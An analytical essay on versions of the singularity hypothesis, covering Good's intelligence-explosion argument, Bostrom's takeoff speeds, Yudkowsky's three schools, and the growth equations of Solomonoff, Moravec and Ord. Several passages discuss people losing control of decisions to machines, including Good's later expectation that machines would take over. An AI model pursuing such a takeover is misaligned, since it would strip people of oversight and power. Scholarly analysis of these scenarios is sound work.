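# Versions of the Singularity Hypothesis and What Each Says About Timing and Speed

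## The central claim and the terms needed to state it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in the future at which technology, especially artificial intelligence, changes human affairs beyond recognition. The idea dates from the first years of computing. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress that seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Computer scientists, novelists, economists and philosophers have since used the word, most giving it their own meaning. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings, including exponential growth, the arrival of superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field) and the moment when growth starts to slow down. He found that many writers use several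 at once.

Most of these versions share a simpler central claim that if human-level AI arrives, human relevance will disappear rapidly afterwards. Human-level AI means machines that can do every intellectual task people do, about as well and at no greater cost. Human relevance disappears when people's work and decisions make little difference to research, production or who holds power. "Rapidly" means within years, or at most a few decades. The claim is conditional and gives no date for human-level AI, so someone who thinks it is two centuries away can still accept the claim.

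Academic discussion usually starts from a stronger claim. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) takes the hypothesis to be that artificial agents will improve themselves and soon surpass the average person's intelligence by orders of magnitude, and he argues that its growth assumptions lack support. If he is right, one argument for the central claim fails, but the claim could still be true, because machines no cleverer than a good engineer could also displace people if the machines were cheap and numerous enough.

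### Five things under one word

Discussions of "the singularity" often conflate an arrival date, a manner of approach, a lag, a mechanism and an outcome. A view on one of these implies very little about the others.

The arrival date is the year in which human-level AI first exists. How gradually machines approach that level is a separate matter. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, gave 41 language models about 12,000 examples of text-based work drawn from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks, and had people with experience of each job grade the results. Progress looks much smoother than a "crashing wave", in which models would go from nearly always failing at tasks of a given length to nearly always succeeding over a short period. A task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, and between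 the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025 the best models went from roughly 60% to above 70% on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Extrapolating the trend gives 88–97% by 2030, which the researchers treat as a fast scenario. These figures are for single text tasks, judged at minimally sufficient quality, and not for whole jobs. The study is decent evidence that the approach to human level can be both gradual and quick, but it isn't evidence about what happens after that.

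The lag is the time between human-level AI and the loss of human relevance. The central claim is only about the lag.

The most discussed mechanism is self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, but copying, speed and low cost could each produce much of the rapid change. Once one system can do a task, its owner can run many copies of it as fast as the hardware allows, paying only for chips and electricity. Sandberg concluded from his survey of growth models that copyable minds would probably bring extremely rapid growth. He also describes a case without feedback, based on a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Human ability stays at a constant level X while machine ability rises linearly, Y(t) = a + bt. The machines then cross the range of human ability in a time equal to the width of that range divided by b. If the distance from an ordinary mind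 to a brilliant one is small compared with a year's progress, the crossing is brief even though machine progress has not accelerated.

The outcome is what life is like afterwards. Humans might be rich and idle, extinct, or in a situation nobody has thought of, and loss of relevance is compatible with most of these. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers how likely advanced AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and got median answers of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Those figures are not the probability of the central claim, because humans who were rich and idle would also have lost their relevance, and many respondents may not have counted that as severe disempowerment.

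### What "human level" leaves unclear

Despite its name, human-level AI will probably never compete with people on equal terms, because machine skills develop at different rates. By the time one system has every human skill, it will be far past human level in many of them. Grace (2015) makes this point in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, using arithmetic as an example. Reaching human level on one task is therefore a very different milestone from reaching it on all tasks, and forecasts vary with the milestone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than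 human workers by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave even odds by 2116.

That last gap is strange. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues could not explain the difference but suspect a framing effect, perhaps because some respondents took "occupations" to include physical work, or thought the question was about adoption when it asked only about feasibility. Whatever the cause, a date for "human-level AI" means little unless the reader knows what question the respondents were asked.

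It also matters which human sets the standard. People differ enormously in their ability at any kind of mental work, which Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* treats as one of the two core problems with the term. The gradings that Mertens and colleagues collected show roughly how much the choice of standard matters. Across all their models and tasks, 60% of outputs were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% matched or beat an average worker's, and 27% beat an average worker's. None of these thresholds is the level of a leading expert. A system that equals the average person at everything would disrupt the job market, but it might contribute little to frontier research, which is done by people well above average.

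Whether a machine counts as human-level can also depend on its cost. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on AI forecasting, asks whether a machine that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year is human-level. For some purposes it is, because such a machine might already be dangerous and its existence would change how governments behave. But it would not replace anyone at work. Grace thinks that human level at any cost could plausibly come years before human level at human cost, and that people merge the two only because they lack separate words for them. If the lag is measured from the ten-billion-dollar machine, part of it is the time the price takes to fall. The definition above measures the lag from when a machine reaches human level at human cost.

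"Every intellectual task" should be read as allowing for trivial exceptions. If a few diners insist on human waiters, AI has not replaced people in all useful work, but as AI Impacts observes, this would hardly make a difference to anything.

### Measuring relevance

Relevance needs some measure, or the central claim can never fail. Three are available, and each has a flaw.

Economists would measure people's economic relevance by labour's share of income. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can perform all economically valuable work. He separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all of the bottleneck work and may leave some of the supplementary work to people. Wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to reproduce what the worker does, and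 labour's share of total income tends to zero. Fortune (2026) pointed out that most human jobs might therefore survive because they are not important enough to replace. This makes the income share a better measure of relevance than the number of jobs. Restrepo's result supports the claim that people would lose economic relevance, but not any claim about how fast, because labour's share could take five years or five hundred to get close to zero.

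Another measure of human relevance is how much science and engineering would slow if every human researcher stopped work tomorrow. By this measure, humans are no longer relevant when research would hardly slow at all. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers about how AI might reach that point. The interviewees agreed that AI would gradually move from assistant to autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would happen after that. Seventeen also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for internal use. If they do, outsiders might learn late that research had come to depend less on humans.

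The hold on decisions is the hardest to observe. People have it if they can overrule machines on things that matter and make their decisions stick. Communications of the ACM illustrates its loss with the "0-person" organisation or government, which runs with nobody in it. Formal authority is a bad guide to who has this hold, because a minister can keep the power to sign while signing whatever the system drafts and being unable to govern without it.

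The three measures can move separately. Suppose a few thousand people own and direct all the machines. Labour's share is close to zero and people do research only as a hobby, but human decisions still determine who holds power. Humans have not yet lost relevance under the definition used here, because that requires all three measures to fall.

### Three invented histories

With those terms fixed, three made-up histories show which facts bear on the central claim.

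| History | Approach to human level | Human-level AI | Relevance gone | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sudden | 2030 | 2032 | 2 years |
| B | Sixty years of steady gains | 2090 | 2095 | 5 years |
| C | Sudden or gradual | 2030 | Not by 2130 | More than 100 years |

Both histories fit the central claim, although A resembles the singularity of popular imagination and B seems to refute it. A commentator in history B, writing in 2060 after thirty years of orderly progress, could fairly say that the people who had predicted an upheaval by 2030 were wrong about its date and suddenness. Those errors would not count against the central claim, which would come true in 2095.

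C refutes it, even though human-level AI arrives exactly when the boldest forecasters predicted, because a century later people still earn much of the income, do important research and run their governments.

So neither a missed date nor slow progress toward human-level AI can count against the central claim. Only the period after AI reaches human level can test it, and if nobody ever builds human-level AI, there is no test. A lag of fifty years would be a borderline case of "a few decades", and I see no sharp cutoff that wouldn't be arbitrary.

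People could also lose control of decisions before human-level AI exists, since the zero-person organisation needs only ordinary automation. That would be serious, but the central claim does not cover it.

AI researchers seem to hold separate opinions on date and lag. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the year by which they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans moved from 2061 to 2047. Grace and colleagues also asked what would follow that milestone, whenever it came. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after the milestone, and a 60% chance thirty years after it. These estimates had hardly changed from the 10% and 50% given in 2016, even though the forecast date had moved fourteen years earlier. This is weak evidence of how long the lag would be, because only 15% of the researchers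 contacted took part and AI could be vastly better than humans without making them irrelevant. It is better evidence that respondents treat date and lag as separate questions.

### Bostrom's takeoff speeds

The usual terms for speed come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom asks how long it would take to get from a machine with human-level general intelligence, if one ever exists, to a radically superintelligent one. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom does not count the years before human level, so if superintelligence came in 2093 in history B, he would call the takeoff "moderate", though most people who had lived through the previous sixty years would call the whole process slow. Other writers do count those years,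 including the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who uses "slow takeoff" to mean a continuous rise that still becomes very fast.

Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as optimization power (the effort going into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). He expects effort to rise after the system reaches human level, first because success attracts money and then because the system contributes effort of its own. He calls the point after which most of the improvement comes from the system itself the "crossover". He also thinks difficulty may fall, since a new human-level machine could gain quickly from extra hardware or from reading the internet. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, but does not rule out a slow one.

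The guide's writer does not accept the argument. The most doubtful step is the claim that rapid progress just before the crossover must either become explosive or mean that the crossover is near. In the discussion below the guide, one participant asks why a machine would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Large language models have since supported this objection, because developers train them on vast amounts of text long before they reach human level. Reading the internet therefore looks mostly used up as a source of sudden gain.

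Takeoff speed also differs from lag, because takeoff ends with superintelligence and the lag ends with the loss of relevance. Superintelligence might arrive within days and then faithfully carry out human decisions for a century, which would be a fast takeoff in history C. Alternatively, cheap copies of merely competent machines could displace people everywhere decades before superintelligence arrived.

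### Yudkowsky's three schools

In 2007, seven years before Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky made a related complaint. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he divided singularity thinking into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

He placed the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, which people can use to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

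The core claim of the event horizon school, which he associates with the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind. The school's strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future, just as nobody could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing at its level.

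The intelligence explosion school includes the statistician I. J. Good and Yudkowsky. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form of this claim, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a critical mass of uranium, and the process rapidly reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

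Yudkowsky argues that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims tend to conflict. Extending the historical curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong forms of both the event horizon and intelligence explosion schools. If the future is unpredictable, the curve is no guide to it, and if minds start to improve at the speed of transistors, progress will outpace the curve. The event horizon and intelligence explosion schools conflict less with each other, but a forecast of rapid ascent to superintelligence still covers a period that is unpredictable under the strong event horizon claim.

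The central claim is also a prediction about the world after human-level AI, so anyone who accepts the strong form of the event horizon has to give it up, along with every other prediction about that world. It doesn't depend on the other two strong claims, since it doesn't require progress to follow a predictable curve or AI to set off a chain reaction of improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers later showed how much can be argued from premises that don't specify a year.

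## I. J. Good, 1965: the machine that designs better machines

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers credits the statistician I. J. Good with the basic argument for an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky counted Good in the intelligence explosion school. Good worked with Alan Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and the two discussed intelligent machines there.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) makes the argument in one paragraph of a paper more than fifty pages long. Most of the rest is about brains and meaning. Good believed that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He therefore spent twenty pages on "cell assemblies", groups of neurons that work as a unit, and only about four on ultraintelligent machines and their value. He expected the first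 ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". The filmmaker James Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that IBM had asked Good in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognise simple visual patterns. Good came away thinking that such networks were as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine.

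### The steps of the argument

The famous paragraph has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
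5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

By Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. It has therefore already left human intelligence behind before it designs anything, and the intelligence explosion only widens the gap.

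The step to "even better machines" is fairly well supported. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a much better designer should be able to improve on it, unless it was already close to the best possible. But Good compares the machine with any one person, and large groups of people design computers. A machine could design better than any one engineer and still be a worse designer than the whole industry that built it. Good partly answered this in an earlier chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought machines could link up and act as a single machine, whereas human committees have to communicate through speech, which is slow.

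People who quote the paragraph often drop the proviso about control, as Barrat points out. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, for example, ends the quotation at "need ever make". The omission changes how close Good seems to the central claim. With the proviso, he describes a world where people no longer need to invent things but may still be in charge. In his 1962 chapter, human scientists "might have to take a back seat" and cheap robots would cause unemployment, but the robots would take their orders from people. Good also wanted there eventually to be only one of the great machines, under the control of the United Nations. People would lose most of their relevance to research and much of their relevance to production, but they would not become wholly irrelevant, because they would still decide who holds power.

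### No rate, no duration and no date

Good doesn't specify in this paragraph how much better each machine would be than the last, how long each would take to design, or when the first would exist. Only the word "explosion" suggests that the process would be fast. If each machine needed fifteen years to design its successor, Good's premises would all still be true, but the improvements would take centuries to add up.

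Good expected the explosion to be fast. In his notes to the 1962 chapter, he traced the idea to a 1951 journal piece and a 1959 IBM report, and explained that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He imagined medicine making giant strides every month. He was comparing the speed with the past record of science, and did not derive it from anything about how machines design machines.

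Good made his forecast separately from his argument. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and in the next sentence, included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he added that this would transform society in an unimaginable way. Vinge quoted both the argument and the forecast in *Technological Singularity*, with an ellipsis between them. The century ended without such a machine. This counts only mildly against the forecast, since "more probable than not" allows nearly even odds of being wrong, and it doesn't affect the argument, which is about what would follow if the machine existed.

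Good's 1962 chapter gives some idea of what his forecast rested on. In it he offered a specific year, 1978, "for what it is worth". To work out the machine's cost, he estimated that the human cerebral cortex has about ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites (the branches that receive signals), and that future electronic components would run about a million times as fast as a neuron. He based the date on little more than the pace of recent work, which he attributed to better computers and, above all, better programming techniques. Programmers could now change a program in minutes rather than weeks, so he expected work on artificial intelligence to grow exponentially for about eight years.

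Good gave the same speed ratio in the 1965 paper and concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", doing a huge number of operations at once. The 1962 figures show why speed alone would not be enough. At best, a component a million times as fast as a neuron could do the work of a million neurons by taking their turns one after another, and the cortex has ten thousand times that many. So Good had a rough idea of how much machinery a brain-like computer would need. He had much less idea of how to organise it. He said people would first have to learn more about brains or thought, and a neuron count can't show how long that will take.

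The forecast is looser than Good's earlier guess of 1978, but that doesn't mean he changed his mind. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces an author's note that dates the paper's first draft to April 1963, soon after the chapter appeared. The two estimates are also consistent, since someone whose best guess is 1978 can put the odds for the whole century at a little over half.

### The missing step from human level

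The central claim is about the time after machines reach human level, but Good's argument starts with a machine already far above that level. He doesn't address how long it would take to get from one to the other. His argument could be entirely correct even if it took two hundred years.

Elsewhere in the paper, Good addresses the gap between human-level and ultraintelligent machines. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that nobody needed a machine as intelligent as a man when people could produce human brains more easily in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost".

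If that is right, the missing step is short. A government that had paid for the human-level machine could probably raise the same sum again, and the delay would be the time it took to raise the money and build the new machine. If a human-level machine cost no more than a human worker and Good's ratio still held, an ultraintelligent machine would cost no more than about two workers. But Good offers only a hedged guess about cost, and he doesn't say how long the step would take.

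Good came closer to giving a reason in his 1962 chapter. He wrote that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only a million of them in human form. He inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby could probably follow at many times the expense, and a "further small percentage increase in cost" would produce a baby Newton or better. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

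This earlier version suits the central claim better than the famous one, because the loop begins with a machine about as clever as the cleverest people, which leaves less of a gap to explain. But the support for it is thin. Evolution may have got from ape to human quickly for reasons unrelated to what the step would cost an engineer. And even if a Newton is only slightly more expensive than an ordinary baby, Newton was not ultraintelligent by the 1965 definition, which requires a machine to far surpass him.

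Good considered possible limits on intelligence. In a note he wondered whether a brain above a certain size might become impossible to organise, just as businesses and countries can be too large, which would explain why people in general are not much more intelligent. He preferred more mundane explanations, such as that a bigger head would make the human body top-heavy, a limit that would not apply to a computer. He called it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but he also described what would happen if it did. In that case, machines would retrieve information, translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but gifted people would find most of the results uninspired. The best remaining hope for an explosion of progress would be specially bred human geniuses.

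Grace's point that machine skills are uneven is a better reason than Good's to think the gap between human-level and ultraintelligent machines is small. A system that has just reached human level need not be ultraintelligent, since it may be no better than a person at the work that limits the pace of research. But because it would already be ahead in other skills, it would have less far to go than a machine that was mediocre at everything.

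### Whether better designers bring an explosion

Good claims too much when he says "unquestionably". Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs a successor that scores 150. If each later gain is half the one before, the next two designs add 25 and 12.5 points. Every machine in this series designs a better one, as Good says, but none ever reaches 200. To get an explosion, he needs the machines to become better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements become harder to find. He may have thought this obvious, but it does not follow from the machines being better designers than people. Critics later built a full objection on such diminishing returns. Yudkowsky, who is much more sympathetic, begins *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) by quoting Good's paragraph. He asks how fast growth would be when minds reinvest their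 abilities in improving themselves, and calls the subject "an open problem".

Design is also only part of making a better machine. Someone has to manufacture the components and test the machine, so even a brilliant designer may have to wait for the factory. In a bracketed note at the end of the 1962 chapter, the editor similarly worries that some scientific problems, such as those in psychical research, might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress. The editor adds that human scientists might keep an advantage in such fields because they can draw on experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

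The central claim depends less on an explosion than one might expect. Suppose the improvements stopped with the first ultraintelligent machine. It would still be far better at science than any human scientist, and if its owners could copy it cheaply, human researchers would soon make little difference, even though the best-known step in Good's argument had failed. It matters more to the central claim whether the earlier step, from human level to a machine that displaces people, is quick, and Good offers a guess about the cost of that step.

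### From survival to extinction

Good opened the 1965 paper with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He expected the machines to cause social problems, but thought they might also solve them, along with older problems that microbes and people had created. In 1962 he had been relaxed about rivalry between the superpowers. He thought that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would presumably agree to connect themselves into one, and that this might be a route to world government.

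Good later became much more pessimistic. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but his longtime assistant Leslie Pendleton later gave Barrat a copy. In it Good quotes his old opening sentence, notes that he wrote it during the Cold War, and says that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He compared people to lemmings and thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

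Pendleton told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, but the passage Barrat quotes shows a narrower change. Good had given up hope that people would keep the machines under control, which was his 1965 condition for calling the first one the last invention people need ever make. In 1998 he therefore expected people to lose control of decisions as well as their place in research, which is much closer to the central claim than his famous paragraph is. He does not withdraw the argument that machines would design better machines, or offer a new date.

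## Solomonoff and Moravec: the arithmetic of ever shorter doublings

Good gave no rate for his intelligence explosion. Twenty years later, Ray Solomonoff gave one, using two equations whose solution reaches infinity after a definite number of years, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had already fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), written a month before that date, noted that the population was still finite.

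Solomonoff took part in the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College where artificial intelligence got its name. In 1960 he invented algorithmic probability, a mathematical theory of prediction, as Grace Solomonoff (2026) recounts in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*.

### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described seven milestones, starting with the Dartmouth meeting.

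| Milestone | What happens | Solomonoff's timing |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth meeting | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and store what it learns | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | A machine about as good as a person at solving problems in several fields | A few years after C and D |
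| F | A machine with about the capacity of all computer scientists together | About 10 years after E |
| G | A machine with many times that capacity | About 11 years after ten thousand brain-sized machines cost $100 million |

His ranges put Milestone E anywhere from the mid-1990s to the late 2040s. Most of that spread comes from his range for Milestone B, the general theory. He thought too few people were working on it because the commercial success of programs packed with facts about one field had drawn students to them. He may have had the order wrong, since large language models now absorb almost any English text, arguably without the theory he expected to come first.

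The equations cover the last stretch, to G. Solomonoff assumed that the price of computing halves every four years when the only computer scientists are human, and that the rate of improvement is proportional to the number of computer scientists, counting machines. So if machines doubled the size of the community, the price would halve every two years. Call the size of the community c, with the human community as 1, and call the computing power that a dollar buys x. Then:

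- dc/dt = Rx, because new machine scientists arrive in proportion to spending, R, and to what a dollar buys.
- d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733c, because more scientists make computing cheaper faster. The constant is ln 2 divided by four years.

Each equation depends on the other, and for any positive R the size of the community becomes infinite in a finite time. With R = 1, which means spending enough in the first year to add the equivalent of the whole human community, this takes about 4.6 years. With R = 0.1 it takes about 11.1 years, and with R = 0.01 about 21.5. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

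Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, which he considered roughly equivalent to the computer science community, would then have cost 100 billion dollars. If the cost halved every four years, it would drop to 100 million dollars by 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which would put the infinity around 2036.

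Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations stop being valid somewhere before that point, not as a prediction, but he thought it "very likely" that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. This looks too confident, because in his equations the community reaches a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before the infinity, when the price of computing would be halving every two weeks. Tenfold growth is easier to believe, since it comes about fourteen months before the infinity and requires a halving roughly every five months. Solomonoff knew that the falling price was the weak point. Each earlier stretch of falling prices had needed a radically new technology, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he admitted that his trust in undiscovered successors was a kind of faith.

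Solomonoff added in an afterthought that brain-equivalent hardware might cost three to ten times as much as he had guessed. But heThought a machine might need far less capacity than ten thousand brains to match the computer science community, because the parts of one machine communicate much better than people do. Good had made the same point about committees in 1962.

Solomonoff compared having a research community a hundred times larger to a century of science and technology arriving in one year, including relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs and computers. He worried that people would not cope, since they had used nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it. He hoped that the machines would explain each new technology in terms people could understand, and that people would refuse to use any technology the machines couldn't explain. The machines could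 also predict the results of social policies. But publishing a prediction can change what people do, and sometimes any of several predictions would come true if published. In those cases he wanted either ethical guidelines for the machine or a human intermediary to decide which prediction to publish.

### The four-year sum

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord counts Solomonoff's paper among a little-known group of early models by computer scientists. The research organisation Forethought published Ord's paper that August.

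Ord gives a simpler version of Solomonoff's model. Computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Once machines do the research, each doubling of their speed halves the time they need for the next one. From then on, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third half a year. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4), so after four years the machines have doubled their speed infinitely many times.

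In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec asked how much of this depends on the assumptions. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers. He first supposed that each extra unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so V = exp(W). If people alone add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the long-run tendency of computing power to double every couple of years.

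In the version he found most realistic, people keep working at the same pace while computers add knowledge in proportion to their speed V, so knowledge W grows as dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution, V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1), looks like an ordinary exponential for a long time and then reaches infinity at t = 0. When V = 1, computers contribute as much as people do, and the time left is exactly the time speed took to double when people worked alone. If that was two years, V reaches infinity two years later.

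Moravec thought V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic". It assumes that discoveries are independent, so that each multiplies the effect of all the others, but a new discovery often makes an old one obsolete. Searching through more knowledge may also take more computing. He therefore tried weaker assumptions. If speed is proportional to knowledge, V = W, progress is exponential and there is no singularity. If the speed of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, then V = W² and there is a singularity again. This surprised him, because he had not expected one under such a weak assumption.

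Whether the gener ​ations take a finite total time depends on how quickly the machines speed up. Suppose the first generation takes two years to produce the next, and the nth generation works n times as fast as the first. The generations then take 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 years and so on, and these times have no finite total. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, they take 2, 0.5, 0.22 years and so on, which adds up to 3.3 years. Ord explains that Moravec eventually located the boundary between the two cases just above n log(n) log(log(n))..., which grows barely faster than n itself. Progress can be fast even without a finite total. In the first example, the first thousand generations take only fifteen years.

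Critics soon questioned the economics. In the mailing-list thread *Re: Hans Moravec*, the programmer Hal Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, as well as losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Another participant complained more broadly that such equations were an attempt to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. More recent models start from that research.

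### The exponent that decides

The usual equation is dA/dt = kA^r, where A measures the ability of AI systems and k sets the initial pace. The exponent r describes how ability affects further progress. If r = 1, doubling A doubles the rate of progress, and A grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate, so each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. The doubling times therefore add up to a finite total, as in the four-year sum.

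To find the date, note that a small gain dA takes a time of dA/(kA^r). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

t* = 1 / (k(r − 1)A₀^(r−1)) if r is greater than 1.

If r is 1 or less, the times have no finite total and there is no singularity. With A₀ = 1 and k = 0.5 a year, so that ability starts out growing at 50% a year, the equation gives these results:

| r | Years until the singularity | Years until A has grown a thousandfold |
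|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 1.1 | 20 | 10 |
| 1.0 | None | 14 |
| 0.9 | None | 20 |
| 0.5 | None | 122 |

Lowering r from 1.1 to 1.0 removes the singularity but adds only four years to the time a thousandfold gain takes. At r = 0.9, where returns are diminishing, the same gain still takes only two decades. If a thousandfold gain were enough to make human researchers irrelevant, the lag would be long only if r were well below 1.

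Ord shows where r comes from in recent models, which borrow the equation dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β) from the economist Charles Jones. L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ accounts for wasted effort, because twice as many researchers working at once usually achieve less than twice as much. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, labour equals the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently the software uses them. When A is that efficiency and the number of chips is constant, labour is proportional to A, and the exponents combine into r = 1 + λ − β. A singularity therefore requires λ to exceed β, and researchers have only recently begun to estimate either for AI.

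Other authors, including Li and colleagues, use r for λ/β. The threshold is still 1, but their r cannot be used in the formula above.

The sharp division at r = 1 is partly a product of the equation's form. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) confirmed that any exponent even slightly above 1 gives a singularity. He then tried dx/dt = x(1 + log x), whose right-hand side grows a little faster than x but more slowly than any power of x above 1. The solution, exp(exp(t) − 1), is a double exponential, which overtakes every ordinary exponential but remains finite at every time t. Squaring the factor (1 + log x) gives a singularity again.

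Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred the double exponential because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

### Loops that move in steps

All these equations are continuous: in them, every tiny improvement immediately helps produce the next one. But a company has to finish training a model before the model can help design its successor. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time. He compares the process to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker thirty metres away. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, too short for most people to notice. The steps in AI research can last months or years.

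If each trip around the loop takes a fixed time, only a finite number of trips fit before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, however large, so the total is also finite. The rule dA/dt = A² reaches infinity in finite time in the continuous model, but it gives only double-exponential growth when applied once per loop.

Ord then lets the generation time vary and proves a theorem with two conditions. A singularity occurs if and only if

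1. the generation times add up to a finite total, and
2. ability eventually passes every finite level as the loops accumulate.

If both conditions hold, infinitely many loops take place before a finite date and raise ability past every level. If the first fails, only finitely many loops take place before any date. If the second fails, ability stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many loops.

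The first condition requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough that their total is finite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, but 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no finite total, even though they also shrink towards zero. The gain per loop doesn't need to grow. Adding the same amount each time is enough, and so is adding 1/n on the nth loop.

Two of Ord's examples show how odd this is, because the process without a singularity would be far more violent to live through. In the first, the nth loop takes a time of 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth loop takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second has a singularity. If both start at A = 1, the first passes 10^600 after four loops, at about time 2.1, when the second has reached about 3. By time 90 the second has reached only about 225, and its singularity comes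 at around time 100.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result while keeping time continuous. In their model, today's progress depends on how capable systems were a fixed time earlier, which represents the delay before companies deploy an improvement. Any fixed delay, however short, prevents the singularity, and growth becomes doubly exponential instead. Both results concern idealised models, so they don't establish how long the delays in AI research are. They show that a model can reach infinity at a finite date solely because it omits the delay.

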